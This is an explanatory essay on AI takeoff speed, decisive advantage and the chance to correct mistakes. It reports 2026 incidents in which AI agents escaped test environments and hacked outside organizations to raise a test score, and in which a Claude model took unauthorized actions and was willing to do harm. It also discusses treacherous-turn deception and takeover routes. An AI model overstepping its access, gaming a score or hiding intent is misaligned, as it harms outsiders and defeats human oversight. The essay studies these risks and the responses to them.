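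Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI system might be less restrained than the United States was. People rarely bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and mass killing horrifies most of them. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power, 35 of the 60 might later get rid of the other 25. A single AI system would not have this problem, and it might have a goal for which more resources were always better. These are reasons to think an AI system might use a decisive advantage if it had one, but they don't make it more likely to gain one.

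A company with a large lead would also have to deal with its own government. Bostrom expected governments to try to take over any project they thought was close to a takeoff, and Christiano thought a state was much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company seize other people's. The lead might then belong to a country with a large army, which would be far better able to use it than the company. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict, and that achieving such a lead could weaken the checks and balances inside a state.

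Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper from the research organization RAND on how the United States should prepare for superintelligence. The paper treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as one of five main uncertainties and recommends keeping many options open. If such an advantage is possible and the United States could keep it, acting alone might make sense, but if AI spreads too easily, no one will be able to dictate terms to the world.

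### What would settle the matter

The most useful measurement would compare leads with the speed of progress. For sharing to cancel out an acceleration, the gap between companies has to shrink as fast as the doubling time does. If AI progress becomes twice as fast and the runner-up is still three months behind, its disadvantage has grown. Raschka measured delays of 71, 130, 95 and 64 days at the release of four leading open models since 2024, but these are too few and too uneven to show a trend. Companies could help by telling an outside auditor when their private models first reached each score, since the lead in private models matters most and can't be seen from public releases.

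Researchers could test how much a lead in AI helps an attacker in cybersecurity. They could have an older model defend a realistic copy of a company's or power grid's computers while a newer one attacks, and repeat this with models three, six and twelve months apart. A short lead would look much less dangerous if defenders usually held out against models a year newer, but if they began to lose to models three months newer, today's gaps would already be a serious concern.

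The industrial route depends mostly on how long robots and factories would take to double their output with little human help. Nobody can measure this until such factories exist, but engineers could track how much human work still goes into building a robot, a chip factory or a power station. If doubling takes years, a company with a lead of a few months would have to take control by hacking, persuasion or using weapons that other people had already built.

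Governments could track how much power people have handed over to AI by recording which weapons, electricity grids and financial systems AI can operate without human approval, which developer's model each one uses, and whether people could still run each system with the model switched off.

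## Whether rapid progress removes the chance to correct mistakes

An AI system in charge of weapons or electricity grids would be much less dangerous if people could notice and correct its mistakes. Engineers have made most technologies safe this way. When boilers exploded or aircraft crashed, investigators studied the wreckage to improve the next design. Yudkowsky expects this method to fail for superintelligence, and rapid progress is one of his reasons.

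### A method that has to work the first time

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AI systems that are too weak to take over the world from those strong enough to do so. They argue that researchers can safely test their methods only on the weak systems, where they can find out why a method failed and try again. If a method fails on the first system strong enough to take over, researchers get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch.

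This argument applies at any speed, because some system will always be the first that could take over. Speed affects how different that system is from the ones researchers have studied. Suppose they need six months to study a new system. If capability doubles every 18 months, the newest system at the end of the study will be about 1.3 times as capable as the one they studied, and most of what they learned will probably still apply. If capability doubles every month, the newest system will be 64 times as capable. A takeoff that fast might skip the stage at which a system could fail badly enough for people to notice but not badly enough to destroy them.

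Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. The first crew that tried to land on the Moon did, but earlier missions had rehearsed most of the steps, and the engineers understood the physics. Yudkowsky's argument therefore relies on his claim that developers don't understand the systems they train, and on weak systems being a poor guide to strong ones. Bostrom's treacherous turn gives some support to the second point, since a weak system might behave well only because it has no chance of taking over.

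### Learning from smaller failures

Someone who expects continuous progress can answer that the first system able to take over the world will come after many that can do only limited damage. Some of those earlier systems should fail visibly. Researchers can study each generation before they build the next, and they can use AI to speed up that research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. AI systems were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone, and he compares using them for alignment research to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

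Amodei also thinks researchers need more time, and he disagrees with the pessimists partly about how much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group wants many years of slower progress because it doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research.

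### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from two companies got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

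On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's tests.

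Amodei writes that the incident at OpenAI hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The incident partly supports those who expect smaller failures before a catastrophe. The AI systems that attacked outsiders were still far too weak to take over the world, and investigators could study what had happened.

It is less clear how much these failures reveal about a real takeover attempt. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research concluded OpenAI's agents were seeking a better score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet, and was willing to do harm to finish its task.

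Agents like these reveal their misbehavior because they pursue an immediate result, whereas a system preparing a treacherous turn might cause no incidents beforehand. The incidents are good evidence that training can produce agents that harm outsiders to reach a goal, but they don't show that every dangerous system will fail early and visibly. They are also poor evidence of how often ordinary products misbehave, because the testers deliberately ran the Claude models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

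Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with aims similar to those of OpenAI's agents, but greater abilities, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, such failures will soon become far more expensive. But this damage would still be less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and very far from a permanent loss of human control.

### Doubts about the alarm

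Some critics think people overreacted to the incidents. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. In his view, people panicked because they accepted the industry's stories about how powerful its products are. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures many important issues.

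Others doubt the broader warnings about self-improving AI. After Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think the company was sincere. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others find it as mundane as replacing paper with spreadsheets.

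Higgins is right that careless engineering was part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits a failure of operational security. But weak barriers explain only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked organizations nobody had asked them to attack. An agent can do this without malice, so the danger doesn't depend on whether "rogue" is the right word.

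Exaggeration is a poor explanation for OpenAI's disclosure, although it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of overstating the power of their products. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the details published in August were much worse than the company's first announcements had implied.

The sceptics have a better case about present systems, whose problems ordinary precautions can mostly control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's AI, although he considers Anthropic's best efforts "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

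### What people did about the warnings

The incidents changed some minds. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse* (2026), he says that this evidence has arrived. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) writes that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

Nolan reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts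 to escape from a test.

The companies did less in response to the smaller warnings that came first. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the public heard of it. Anthropic had already described both of the alignment problems behind its incidents in the safety documents it publishes with new models, but the incidents still happened.

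The pauses were also too short to change the general pace much. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the company's pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

Axios explains that everyone may be safer if all the AI companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. When so many of the people building a technology say they can't slow it down by themselves, more warnings alone are unlikely to be enough. A gradual takeoff gives people time to see what is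 going wrong, but they still need a way to act together.

### Ten years of progress in one

Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether the law covers incidents during tests.

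If the investigations open in late December, they will begin about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. How much such a delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how much progress AI would make during three delays, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace. The first and last delays are illustrative.

| Response | Progress meanwhile at twice the old pace | Progress meanwhile at ten times the old pace |
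|---|---|---|
| Six weeks to study a new model | 12 weeks | 14 months |
| Five months to open an investigation | 10 months | just over 4 years |
| One year to introduce a regulation | 2 years | 10 years |

If progress became ten times faster, a regulator that used to respond within a year would have to respond within about five weeks to face the same amount of change. If progress kept accelerating, even that would soon be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

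Responding to mistakes too slowly could be a problem even without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade even if no software feedback loop develops and companies soon stop adding computing power. If progress became ten times faster and never accelerated further, a response that took one year would still arrive after ten years' worth of progress at the old rate.

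The figures assume that officials start work only after something has gone wrong. A government that already had inspectors inside the companies, the legal power to halt a training run and clear conditions for using that power could act within days. Rapid progress is therefore much worse for a plan that relies on passing new laws after each accident than for one that relies on existing rules and powers.

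### Whether safety research would keep up

Ten years of progress in one year would be less alarming if that year also brought ten years of safety research. AI could do some of that research, so the danger depends largely on how much safety work speeds up relative to capabilities.

Suppose AI makes all capability research ten times as fast. It also makes 80% of safety research ten times as fast, but the other 20% takes as long as before. Safety research then runs

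1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. Each new generation of AI would arrive after only 36% as much safety research as it would have had at the old pace. To restore the balance, a company would have to wait nearly three times as long between generations or put much more of its effort into safety.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Capabilities researchers can often use a score to check whether an idea worked. Safety researchers need to know how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried, and a wrong answer may look convincing. In METR's November results, models failed at designing new tests of AI, a task close to safety work.

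People would also have to check safety research done by AI systems they had no reason to trust yet. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper by Chan and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. If OpenAI had a thousand people to supervise that work, each would be responsible for the output of 20,000 researchers. Other AI systems could do most of the checking, but then people would need good evidence that those systems were reliable.

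Some safety work is easier to measure, such as finding and fixing flaws in software. In an open letter that Gans quotes, AI companies argue that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years. These fixes could make the world harder to attack, even if they did little to show whether an AI system's goals were safe. Companies can also move staff to safety work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from its capabilities teams to projects that include alignment. The move would narrow the gap, though Anthropic hasn't shown that this would be enough to close it.

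### Attempts to buy time

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors inside the companies would supervise them. Governments could also limit how fast capabilities grow, monitor the riskiest experiments, and keep the option of shutting them down. Chan and colleagues also propose developing, in advance, ways to verify international agreements, so that countries could slow down together without fear of falling behind.

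Reporting and auditing are the easiest of these measures to start. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. A speed limit would be harder to enforce because there is no agreed measure of speed. METR's analyses of the same scores gave widely different results, so a company could plausibly claim to be well within a limit that a regulator thought it had broken.

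In November 2026 Anthropic tried to gain a little time by acting alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, the CEO, said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

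The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run can use whatever that research discovers in the meantime. The figure doesn't measure how much safer the delayed AI system will be. Six weeks of security work might be very valuable even if it hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive.

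Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Such a rule sets a minimum length for each round of AI improving AI, so by Ord's argument it rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. If every model were twice as capable as the last and nothing else slowed the process, 60-day waits would allow six doublings a year, or a 64-fold gain. Waits of 14 days would allow 26 doublings, or a gain of about 67 million-fold.

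Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months and 14-day waits by 37 days. They expect such short delays because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for earlier milestones are similar, but they come from the same model, so they add little independent support. All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

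The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) raised that speed to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. The AI Futures Project also proposed a long delay in July, saying that superintelligence should wait until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

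Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also says, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An extra year or two would use up that lead, so the United States could hardly take the time he wants unless China slowed down too.
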